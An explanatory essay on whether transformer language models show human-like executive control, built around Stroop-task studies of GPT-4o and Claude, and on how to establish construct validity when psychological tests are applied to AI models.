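Psychologists often divide attention into alerting, orienting and executive control, which resolves conflicts between competing responses. In a transformer, attention is a calculation that gives different weights to different tokens. *Opening the Window of the Mind* calls the resemblance between the two superficial. In their widely discussed study, *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) used the Stroop task to test whether models with transformer attention also have executive control. They posted their first results in January 2025, and *PNAS Nexus* published the final version in June 2026.

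Patel and colleagues showed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet images containing lists of up to 40 words and asked them to either read the words or name the ink colours. There were five kinds of list. The table combines results from the journal's press release, *AI fails classic attention test* (EurekAlert!), with details from TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*, heise's *Stroop effect* and Patel's Bluesky account, suketupatel.bsky.social (2025).

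| List | Would reading the word give the right colour? | Accuracy at naming the ink |
|---|---|---|
| Matching colour words | Yes | 100%, with a drop at 40 words |
| Mismatched colour words | No | GPT-4o: 91% at 5 words, 57% at 10, 22% at 20, 15% at 40. Claude: 76% at 20, 24% at 40 |
| Mixed list, mismatched items only | No | Falls to near 0% |
| Neutral office words | No | 75%, apparently with 10 words |
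| Strings of the letter X | There is no word | 100% |

When asked to read the words instead, both models were nearly perfect on the same images. People slow down when the word and ink colour don't match, but they still name the ink colour. According to Patel's posts, human accuracy is 97 per cent over 1,500 words.

News reports give different results at 40 words. *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) gives 1 per cent for GPT-4o and 10 per cent for Claude, while the press release gives 15 and 24 per cent. The lower figures probably come from the mixed lists and the higher ones from lists in which every word was mismatched. Patel also posted the higher figures and stated that the lists were mismatched, so these are the better figures to cite for that condition.

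In the abstract of the final version, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, Patel and colleagues conclude that transformer attention is "fundamentally limited" in resolving conflict across long contexts. They propose building in control mechanisms like those of biological attention, which they consider crucial for artificial general intelligence. They are inferring a missing mechanism from a pattern of scores, and generalizing from two models to the whole architecture.

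The mixed lists offer the best behavioural support for this view. A model that names the ink of some items and reads others should do no worse when matching words are added. But both rules give the same answer on a matching word, so the item doesn't show the participant which rule applies. Michael Kane and Randall Engle reported a related effect in people in 2003. When most words matched their ink, participants with low working memory spans made more errors on the rare mismatched ones. Kane and Engle called this goal neglect because the participants knew the instruction but failed to keep acting on it. The models' behaviour fits that description well, whatever its cause.

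One of Patel's demonstrations shows that knowing about the test isn't enough to pass it. In January 2025 the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an image of ten mismatched words and no instructions. Claude identified the Stroop task and listed each word with its colour, but got only seven of the ten right according to EurekAlert!, or 80 per cent according to Patel's posts. The sample is small, since seven out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy from about 35 to 93 per cent, and Claude hadn't been asked to name the colours.

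### Small text and lost places

A model might fail on long lists because the coloured letters become too small to see clearly. The strings of X controlled for this. According to heise, each string had as many letters as the colour word it replaced, and the models were completely correct only in this condition. They could evidently detect the colours when there was nothing to read, so the size of the letters does not fully explain the failures.

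Matching words are a much weaker control, because a model could get them all right by reading the words and ignoring the ink. The abstract still stresses how well the models did on them.

Losing one's place in the list is harder to rule out. Suppose a model skips a word and from then on names the ink of the next item. It would be right by chance about 25 per cent of the time with four equally common colours, and about 17 per cent with six. The scores of 15 and 24 per cent at 40 words are closer to these figures than to the zero that a model would score on a mismatched list if it only read the words. Patel, Wang and Fan's *Supplementary Materials* (January 2025) described the decline as "toward chance levels", which would also fit guessing or losing one's place.

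The other conditions favour reading as the main cause. Slips would also leave some correct answers on mixed lists, but accuracy on the mismatched items in those lists fell to near zero. Dolan also reports that the failing models went back to reading the text. The models kept their place when they read words and when they named the colours of X strings, so they had no general difficulty with long lists. Still, conflict can't explain the drop in accuracy on matching lists of 40, because the words and colours agreed. Whatever caused that drop probably also caused some of the errors on the longest mismatched lists.

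The result for office words fits Patel's account poorly. A word such as "stapler" doesn't name a colour, so there is no competing answer to suppress, but accuracy still fell from 100 to 75 per cent. On mismatched colour words it was 57 to 75 per cent, according to Patel's posts. If those figures come from lists of the same length, much of the loss occurred with readable words alone, without any conflict between colours. In people, neutral words interfere far less than conflicting ones. The models may have had trouble matching each colour to the right word.

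### Training, prompts and newer models

Patel told Dolan that models, like people, have had much more practice at reading than at naming colours. This difference in practice is a standard explanation of the Stroop effect in people. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that children who can't yet read show little interference, and that it grows as reading becomes automatic. In 1990 Jonathan Cohen, Kevin Dunbar and James McClelland reproduced the effect in a small neural network by training it more on words than on colours.

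The explanation still leaves a role for control, because their network also had units that represented the current task and strengthened the relevant pathway. But poor performance could reflect either weak control or an unusually large imbalance in how much each task was practised. "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task", Patel said, adding that with more data they could probably handle longer lists reliably. He would regard this as a task-specific skill, not general control. That distinction is reasonable, but one task can't test it. If more training on the same architecture would remove the failure, the failure is poor evidence that the architecture lacks a part.

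The results for the two models in the study already suggest this. At 20 mismatched words, Claude named 76 per cent of the colours correctly and GPT-4o only 22 per cent. Both are transformers, so what they have in common can't explain why Claude stayed so much more accurate.

The wording of the prompt can also change accuracy greatly. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on single coloured words. When they asked only for the ink colour, it was right on 60.0 per cent of the mismatched words. When they told it to ignore the written word, accuracy fell to 31.1 per cent, possibly because mentioning the word gave it more weight. Across nine more wordings, accuracy ranged from 24 to 97 per cent.

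Patel and colleagues also tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in September 2025. TechRadar quotes them as finding only "slight" improvements, although with a smaller sample. This weakens the objection that their main results are out of date, but it doesn't cover models released since. Other studies found less interference in larger models. The excess of Stroop errors in *CogBattery* was much smaller in its largest models, and two of the models in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025) named every colour correctly. However, those two models were shown only two words per image, and *CogBattery* used text labels instead of coloured letters, so neither result contradicts a collapse on long lists.

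*What Color Is the Text?* (2025) argues that improved scores may not reflect real control. It put the question inside the image, so that the model processed the question and the coloured word through the same visual system, and the Stroop effect returned. This change also adds an auxiliary demand, because the model has to find the question and separate it from the words it asks about. Good performance therefore depends on how the question is presented, which is a practical weakness even if poor inhibition isn't the cause.

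### Is writing a program cheating?

TechRadar reports that GPT-5 did the Stroop task flawlessly when it wrote and ran code. Patel and colleagues don't count this as success because they think the task measures the suppression of a dominant response, so any method that avoids the conflict defeats its purpose. Patel compares using code to blurring your vision to keep from reading the words. He applies the same objection to written reasoning.

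He is right if the claim is narrow. A program that measures pixel colour never has to resist reading, so its success is not evidence of how well the model resists.

But the rule also makes a human limitation part of the construct. People have to inhibit reading to name the ink colour because they can't analyse pixels in their heads. A system that can get the answer another way may not need inhibition to follow the instruction. Millière and Rathkopf consider dismissing a model's competence merely because it works differently from a person's to be a form of anthropocentric bias. They think a reliable method that meets the goal should be judged by how widely it works.

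A model that reasons in writing, for example "word 1 says red, ink is blue", still has to get the ink colour from the image while the word is visible. The writing breaks the task into smaller steps and provides a reminder of the rule, but the word and ink still conflict at each step. People who mutter the instruction to themselves do something similar, and few psychologists would discard their results.

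The disagreement is about which conclusions the study can support. Patel and colleagues exclude tools and reasoning to isolate one process, then draw conclusions about adaptive behaviour and general intelligence. Because adaptive behaviour includes choosing a good method, these broader conclusions need evidence from tasks in which the tools don't help. Patel suggests one reason to expect such tasks, which is that each added tool still relies on a model that makes errors. He also told Dolan that the models he studied were inconsistent about when they used code, so a user can't count on them to use the better method.

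### A strong word and a weak colour

Looking inside a model can help to decide whether it fails to suppress the word or receives too little information about the colour. Teker and colleagues examined CLIP, which converts an image and a sentence into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measures how similar they are:

s(I, T) = f(I) · g(T) / (|f(I)| |g(T)|)

Here f(I) is the embedding of the image and g(T) the embedding of the sentence. The value is highest when the two point in the same direction. Teker and colleagues tested CLIP on colours by comparing each image with ten sentences, such as "The text is written in red color", and taking the most similar one as the answer. On 90 colour words written in a mismatched ink, CLIP chose the right ink colour 18 times. When the sentences described what the text said instead, it chose the right word 88 times. When scrambled letters replaced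 the colour word, about 78 per cent of its choices matched the ink.

CLIP computes the image's embedding without using the sentences, so no instruction can influence the embedding. CLIP has no goal to maintain or neglect. It still makes the characteristic Stroop error, because the word affects the embedding more than the ink colour does. A similar bias in a chat model therefore isn't necessarily a failure of executive control.

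Teker and colleagues supported this explanation in two ways. First, they measured how different CLIP's embeddings of pairs of images were, and found that adding words to plain colours separated the embeddings much more than adding colours to grey words did. This result is correlational, so it doesn't show that the difference causes the errors.

They then intervened by subtracting the typical pattern for one word or colour from an embedding and adding the pattern for another:

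E′ = E − μ(source) + μ(target)

Changing the word in this way made the image more similar to the sentence about the new word for every pair of words. Changing the ink colour worked for only 36.67 per cent of the pairs. This is causal evidence that the word patterns influence CLIP's choices. The failure with colours is harder to interpret. The colour patterns had an average length of 2.99 and were nearly parallel, with a cosine of about 0.79, so replacing one with another moves the embedding by only about

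2.99 × √[2 × (1 − 0.79)] ≈ 1.9

The word patterns were more than twice as long as the colour patterns, and more distinct. CLIP may represent colour weakly, or the method may have captured only part of how it represents colour, as Teker and colleagues acknowledge.

They ran the intervention only on CLIP, so it can't directly explain the behaviour of GPT-4o, whose internals OpenAI hasn't published. A weak colour signal in CLIP also doesn't make the task impossible for models built on it. LLaVA, a chat model that receives its images through a CLIP encoder, named only the ink colour for 54.4 per cent of the mismatched words, even though the question, "What color is the word in this image?", could also be understood as asking about the word's meaning.

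Psychologists have proposed a comparable explanation for people. In *Speed and Lateral Inhibition of Stimulus Processing Contribute to Individual Differences in Stroop-Task Performance*, researchers recorded brain activity while participants passively looked at words and coloured objects. The difference in timing between each person's brain responses to colours and to words was related to how much interference that person showed in the Stroop task. The researchers doubt that individual differences in interference mainly reflect executive control. If they are right, even a human Stroop score partly measures how quickly the person processes colours and words.

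### Removing the parts that respond to conflict

Hu looked for conflict adaptation in 13 open vision-language models. Each image contained two colour names in coloured ink, and the model had to name both inks in order. When the second word's ink didn't match its meaning, 12 of the 13 models gave the correct ink colour a higher probability if the first word was also mismatched than if it matched. The exception was one of the two models that named every colour correctly. Repeated features could explain the effect in some human studies, but not here, because the two words never shared a colour.

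But the resemblance to human conflict adaptation is loose. A person finishes one trial before the next begins, while these models received both words at once. Hu also points out that a mismatched first word may clarify the task. If the first word is "red" in red ink, the answer "red" fits both reading and colour naming, whereas the answer "blue" for "red" in blue ink fits only colour naming. The model could then do better on the second word because it has identified the right rule, without any increase in control.

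To look for a mechanism, Hu used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. Hu then grouped the features that tended to be active together. One group in InternVL 3.5 4B was more active when both words were mismatched. Because this was only a correlation, Hu set the group's features to zero to test whether they affected performance. Errors on mismatched second words rose from 17.5 to 59.2 per cent after a matching first word and from 2.5 to 20.8 per cent after a mismatched one. Performance on matching second words hardly changed.

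This intervention shows that the features help the model handle mismatched words. It is less clear whether they produce conflict adaptation. If they did, removing them should have reduced the advantage of a mismatched first word, but the gap between the two error rates grew from 15 to 38 percentage points. The features also respond to many other kinds of text, and without them the model sometimes answered "ink" instead of a colour. Removing them therefore seems to have damaged a more general function, perhaps choosing a suitable answer.

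The result is also a single dissociation, so it has the same weakness as H.M.'s case had before anyone described K.F. Words that match their ink colour are easier because reading and colour naming give the same answer, so almost any damage might leave performance on them intact. The evidence would be stronger if removing a second group of features impaired reading but not colour naming under conflict, or if, as a control, removing equally active but unrelated features did little harm.

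### Gates that a transformer can learn

Patel and colleagues argue that transformers lack an explicit mechanism for top-down control. Training can still produce a mechanism that nobody designed, and in 2024 Aaron Traylor, Jack Merullo, Michael Frank and Ellie Pavlick looked for one. They started from a theory of human working memory in which circuits between the frontal cortex and deeper parts of the brain act as gates. An input gate determines what enters memory, and an output gate determines which stored item influences the next response.

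Traylor and colleagues trained small transformers on a memory task. At each step, the model received a symbol, an instruction to store or ignore it, and the name of one of two memory locations. It had to say whether the symbol matched the one last stored in that location. The task was designed so that the model could succeed only by disregarding recent symbols it had been told to ignore and keeping the contents of the two locations apart.

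Attention compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier one and gives more weight to the tokens whose keys match closely. In the trained models, the keys came to act as input gates, since they depended on whether a symbol was to be stored. The queries acted as output gates by selecting the right location. Traylor and colleagues tested this by transferring internal activity from one sequence to another and checking whether the answers changed accordingly. Their evidence is therefore causal, whereas Gong and Zhang found only a correlation between dispersed attention and errors in transformers trained on n-back.

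Transformers develop the gates only when the training tasks reward gating. The models that develop them are better at applying what they have learned to new cases and at keeping several items separate in memory. This is evidence that standard attention can support some selective control. It doesn't show that GPT-4o or Claude learned anything similar from ordinary text and images, and storing the right symbol is a different problem from overriding a strong habit of reading. Patel's models may well have lacked the control that long Stroop lists require, but their shared architecture wouldn't by itself have prevented them from learning it.

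## Evidence needed for each kind of claim

How much evidence a study needs depends on what it claims. Patel and colleagues drew two conclusions from the same scores. They had good evidence that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet misname colours in long lists, but much weaker evidence that transformers lack a mechanism for control. Many papers that introduce tests for language models offer little evidence.

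For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from major conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. A paper could meet this generous standard by suggesting that its design captured users' intentions better. Most papers (78.2 per cent) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just 16.0 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These figures are approximate because the experts agreed only moderately on papers that two of them read. They also describe benchmarks in general, so borrowed neuropsychological tests may do better or worse.

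One of the review's examples is GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid measure of school maths performance, but they want a clearer justification when researchers interpret the scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

### Three theories of validity

Psychologists have three influential theories of what makes a test valid. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed the oldest in 1955. In their view, a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a web of lawful relations to other constructs and to observable things. Working memory is whatever relates to reasoning, attention and span tasks in the way the theory describes, and a test of it is valid if its scores show those relations. To validate the n-back task for language models this way, a researcher would have to predict which other scores n-back scores should and shouldn't correlate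 with, then check those predictions across many models.

In 1989 Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, asked whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score. Suppose a hospital wants to use n-back scores to choose a model to track changes in patients' medication. It would need evidence that models with higher scores make fewer mistakes in that job, but it wouldn't have to establish that any model has a working memory. Messick would also have the hospital consider what happens to patients if the score is misleading.

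Denny Borsboom and colleagues gave a stricter definition in 2004, under which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Even large correlations can't establish this. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) points out that showing that working memory exists took a long time even in people. Theorists proposed it in 1974, and psychologists needed decades of experiments to separate it from short-term memory. The causal condition is easier to examine in models, because researchers can change a model's parameters, training data or input and see how the score changes. But the part of a model that causes its score may not explain why another model scores higher.

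### The case for a network

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that Cronbach and Meehl's theory suits language models best. He thinks Borsboom's theory is too demanding, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. Researchers who look inside models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge. Freiesleben still wants to keep words like "reasoning", because they can help people predict what a model will do. He objects that Messick and Kane say too little about what a test measures, though Kane accepted that theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network to support them.

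Freiesleben would build a test of reasoning in four steps:

1. Describe how reasoning relates to narrower tasks and to other abilities.
2. Design a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing a number sequence, and check that it agrees with other benchmarks of the same task.
3. Combine the results into a reasoning score and see whether it correlates with other abilities as the network predicts.
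4. Where it doesn't, revise the benchmarks or the network.

For the network, he suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human abilities. In his example, reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores but be unrelated to emotional intelligence. He admits that the theory may not fit language models, but he starts from it because people will understand "reasoning" in the human sense whatever researchers intend.

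Existing data fit human theories poorly. Ilić and Gignac couldn't get the groups they had taken from human intelligence research to fit their data, and the human grouping of tasks in *CogBattery* was not significantly better than random groupings. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran a broader check with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They labelled each benchmark with the concept its creators said it measured and dropped eight that barely separated the models or gave unreliable rankings because of answer formatting. If the labels were right, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they didn't.

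They found the same problem in the answers to single questions. Their statistical model gives each language model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this once with a single ability per language model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They compared how well the two versions predicted held-out answers. The table shows how much using separate abilities improved the AUROC.

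| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Two reasoning benchmarks seem to have slightly less in common than a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark. The clearest separation is between refusal (turning down harmful requests) and over-refusal (turning down harmless ones). But both may reflect a single tendency, because a language model that refuses a lot will score well on refusal and badly on over-refusal. The statistical model can't represent an ability that raises one score and lowers the other unless researchers first reverse one of the scores, as Desai and colleagues did for some other pairs.

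In a joint analysis, a shared scoring format predicted these correlations better (coefficient 0.275) than a shared concept did (0.138). Likewise, if two borrowed working memory tests both require one-letter replies, their scores may correlate because some models handle that format badly. To address this problem, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959 that researchers measure each construct with several methods and use each method for several constructs.

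These problems don't defeat Freiesleben's proposal, since checks of this kind can reveal when a benchmark measures something other than what it is named for. BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, includes questions like who is strong if Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, with an average difference of 0.15 between the correlations.

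The proposal is weaker on what to do when theory and data disagree. Freiesleben advises researchers to suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is still immature. If they always do so, no result can count against the human theory. Researchers could avoid this by stating beforehand which results would make them revise the network. But Freiesleben acknowledges that revising it changes what "reasoning" means. He started with a human theory so that the word would match what readers understand by it, and after a revision it may no longer do so.

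A network can also fit the data for the wrong reason, because model size alone can produce many of the positive correlations that the human theory predicts. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* partly addresses this with a statistical model in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, allowing for measurement error. This approach removed a dominant factor that had mostly tracked size. Freiesleben himself says that a good fit only partly justifies describing language models in the terms of human psychology. It is therefore reasonable to require a network from anyone who names an ability, but a network can't show how the language model produces its answers.

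### Replace human tests, keep them or learn from animal research

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop treating scores on human tests as measurements of human traits in models. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. Before anyone compares models with people, they demand measurement invariance, which means that the test works in the same way in both groups. Their equation is the one for latent variables, with a baseline αᵢ added for each item:

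xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢF + eᵢ

A person and a model with the same amount of the trait F should have the same chance of each answer. If the loading λᵢ differs between people and models, equal scores don't mean equal amounts of the trait.

Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a personality questionnaire 100 times. Openness explained about 36 per cent of the variation in people's answers to an item about being inventive, but 6 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's answers. This is weak evidence of a difference between models and people, because all 100 runs came from one model. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating one model as a population is disputable.

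Sühr and colleagues' better argument is that a model can easily match a human average. On this questionnaire, average human scores for the five traits lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Half the items are reversed, so a model that gives the same answer to every item scores exactly 3. They follow Meehl in asking for riskier predictions, which would be very unlikely to come true if the theory were wrong.

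Sühr and colleagues prefer new tests of traits on which models actually differ, but they also accept recalibrating existing tests. The strongest objection is that new tests face the same difficulties. Measurement theory requires a defined population, and they admit that nobody knows what a representative sample of models would be. One leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many built on a few base models. Developers may also release only the models that did well in their own tests. And if a new test uses a word like "reasoning", Freiesleben's point about how readers understand it still applies.

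In *The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology* (November 2026), Nicolas Yax and Stefano Palminteri defend using psychology's behavioural methods to study language models. Psychologists developed these methods to study minds without direct access to the brain, and researchers are in a similar position with models that are too large to understand easily and whose developers rarely disclose how they were trained. The chapter covers the main safeguards, including ways to handle random sampling, prompt wording, contamination and the conversion of pictures into text. Yax and Palminteri treat inference from behaviour as Bayesian, so a result supports an explanation to the extent that it was more likely under that explanation than under its rivals. They also ask researchers to consider the model's "umwelt", the way it perceives and interacts with the world, when choosing a task.

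Sühr and colleagues' argument about invariance is the most serious challenge to this position. Good safeguards can show that a score doesn't come from memorised items or a lucky prompt, but they don't establish that the test measures the same thing in models as in people.

In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) recommend learning from research on animals, where scientists have both underestimated and overestimated abilities. In early studies, researchers concluded that dogs can't keep track of hidden objects. The experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. The dogs failed because the container distracted them, and later tests without this distraction suggest that they can track hidden objects. Scientists made the opposite mistake in the early 1900s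 with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from his owner.

Test results from language models can also be misleading. A model may fail at adding large numbers because its software splits them into awkward tokens, and it does much better when researchers reduce that problem. In a NeurIPS talk, *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*, Melanie Mitchell recommended studying models with methods from research on babies and animals.

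On this view, the problem with human tests is that they assume a human participant. Adding controls may not help if the task itself makes no sense for a model, just as better statistics wouldn't have fixed the container test for dogs. Unlike dogs, models may have read about object permanence tests and their expected results. Animal research offers little guidance on this problem, so Yax and Palminteri's advice on contamination is more useful here. Object permanence is also a concept from human psychology, so Sühr and colleagues could again ask whether it means the same thing in another kind of system.

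Machine psychology and the comparative approach overlap considerably. Eric Schulz co-wrote both the comparative paper and the review by Hagendorff and colleagues, and the idea of an umwelt comes from the study of animals. The sharper disagreement is with Sühr and colleagues, over whether researchers may use the name of a human ability before showing that the test works the same way in models. Researchers can often avoid this dispute by making a weaker claim.

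### Five claims in order of strength

The order below is a synthesis. No single source proposes it, but each requirement comes from the work named beside it.

1. The model scored X on this version of the test. Bean and colleagues ask for an estimate of uncertainty with every main score and a check that the scoring program reads the replies correctly. The claim covers only the prompt and settings that the researchers used.
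2. The model can handle this kind of problem. For this, Bean and colleagues recommend items that represent the whole range of the task, reworded versions, tests for contamination, and separate checks of skills such as following the answer format. Freiesleben would add a second, independently built test of the same task that gives similar results.
3. The model has an ability that predicts other behaviour. Freiesleben's network requires the score to correlate with related abilities and not with unrelated ones, and to predict an outcome outside the tests. The results of Desai and colleagues show why the tests should also differ in format.
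4. The model uses a process like the human one. Sühr and colleagues require evidence of measurement invariance and a prediction that could easily have failed. Elena Callegari and Annika Simonsen (2026), in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, explain why similar results aren't enough with the example of birds and aeroplanes, which both fly but do so by very different means.
5. A named internal mechanism causes the result. Borsboom's definition requires a causal link, and the most direct way to test for one is to change the mechanism and see whether the score changes as predicted.

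Claims about an ability need particular care, because a prediction can succeed for a trivial reason. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 leading models what they intended to do and then observed their behaviour in four tasks. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, stated intentions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people. In separate conversations, the link disappeared for most models, though it remained for some behaviours, such as implicit bias. Apparently, the models had matched their behaviour to answers that were still in the input. A study that uses card-sorting scores to predict how a model copes with changing instructions should therefore run the card-sorting test and the instruction task in separate conversations.

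Claims about a human-like process and claims about a mechanism don't depend on each other. A researcher could find the mechanism behind a model's card sorting and discover that it is nothing like what people do. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, suggest separating such questions using a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. The first kind of claim concerns the procedure and the second concerns the parts, and two systems can use the same procedure with entirely different parts.

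### An audit of one card-sorting result

The numbers in this example are invented. A model takes a 60-card text version of a card-sorting test. The sorting rule changes every ten cards, no card is ambiguous, and the prompt names the Wisconsin test and lists the three possible rules. Over 50 runs, the model sorts 84 per cent of the cards correctly, compared with 80 per cent for a group of people. The researchers announce that the model has human-level cognitive flexibility. A second team then tests the same model and similar groups of people on other versions.

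| Version | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 80% |
| Prompt gives the rule before every card | 99% | 99% |
| Rule never changes | 97% | 96% |
| Parcels instead of cards, test not named | 82% | 79% |
| Parcels, possible rules not listed | 58% | 76% |
| Original, with unrelated text between cards | 83% | 69% |

**The score.** The 50 runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, so the standard error is 5/√50, or 0.7 points, and the 95 per cent interval is roughly 83 to 85 per cent. A perfect reasoner who didn't know when the rule would change would average one error while finding the first rule and 1.5 errors after each of the five changes. That makes 8.5 errors in 60 cards, or 86 per cent correct. A score of 95 per cent would have suggested that the model could predict the changes, but 84 per cent does not, so the claim that the model achieved this score on this version still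 holds.

The model is almost perfect when the prompt gives the rule, so it can read the cards and use the answer format. Its score barely falls when parcels replace the cards and the prompt leaves out the name of the test, so the score doesn't depend on the familiar wording. However, when the prompt stops listing the possible rules, the model's score drops by 24 points and people's scores drop by only 3. The claim about what kind of problem the model can solve therefore has to be narrowed to say that it can use written feedback to work out which of several listed rules applies, but is much worse at finding an unlisted rule.

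**The rival explanation.** Suppose the second team compares two explanations. One is that the model has a general ability to adapt when rules change. The other is that it has learned a routine for choosing among listed rules. Bayes' rule says how far a result should shift the odds between them:

new odds = old odds × P(result if general ability) / P(result if routine)

The team starts with even odds that the model has the general ability or only the routine. The team estimates that the probability of scoring above 80 per cent on the original test is 0.90 for a model with the general ability and 0.75 for a model with only the routine. The ratio is 1.2, so the result raises the probability of a general ability from 50 to 55 per cent. The result that prompted the announcement is therefore weak evidence, because a model with only the routine would be nearly as likely to achieve it.

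The version without listed rules separates the explanations much better. The team judges that a model with the general ability has a 0.15 probability of scoring below 60 per cent, compared with 0.60 for a model using the routine. Such a score lowers the odds of a general ability from 1.2 to 0.3, which is a probability of 23 per cent. These inputs are judgements, and the calculation leaves out every other explanation, but a critic can try different figures and see whether the conclusion changes.

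**An ability that predicts other behaviour.** The team gives the original card-sorting test to 30 models and measures, in separate conversations, how well each one copes when a user changes the instructions halfway through a job. The two scores correlate at 0.62, but this is weak evidence of flexibility because both also correlate with the models' average on general benchmarks, at 0.75 for card sorting and 0.78 for coping with new instructions. When the team controls for that average, the correlation between card sorting and coping falls to 0.08. Its confidence interval runs from −0.29 to 0.44 if the models are all independent, and would probably be wider if they are not.

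A company could still use card sorting to choose a model, and Messick and Kane's theory might support that use, although the general benchmarks would predict performance better. Under Cronbach and Meehl's theory, the team has no good reason to say the score measures flexibility. The interval is too wide to rule out a separate ability, so the flexibility claim is unsupported but not refuted.

**A human-like process.** If the model kept track of excluded rules as people do, unrelated text between the cards should lower its score as well as theirs. People lose 11 points and the model loses 1, probably because the earlier feedback stays in its input. The team could test this explanation by giving people a written record, which should remove most of their loss. For now, the similar scores on the original test don't support the claim that the model uses a human-like process.

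**A named mechanism.** The model is open, so the team can look inside it. They find a set of attention heads that are especially active after the word "wrong" and call them a switching mechanism. Turning these heads off lowers accuracy on the original test from 84 to 52 per cent, while turning off the same number of other heads lowers it only to 82 per cent. The heads therefore contribute to the result, but turning them off also lowers accuracy from 97 to 60 per cent on the version where the rule never changes, so they probably help the model use feedback in general. To justify the name, the team would need to find parts whose removal increases errors only after a rule change, and ideally show a double dissociation.
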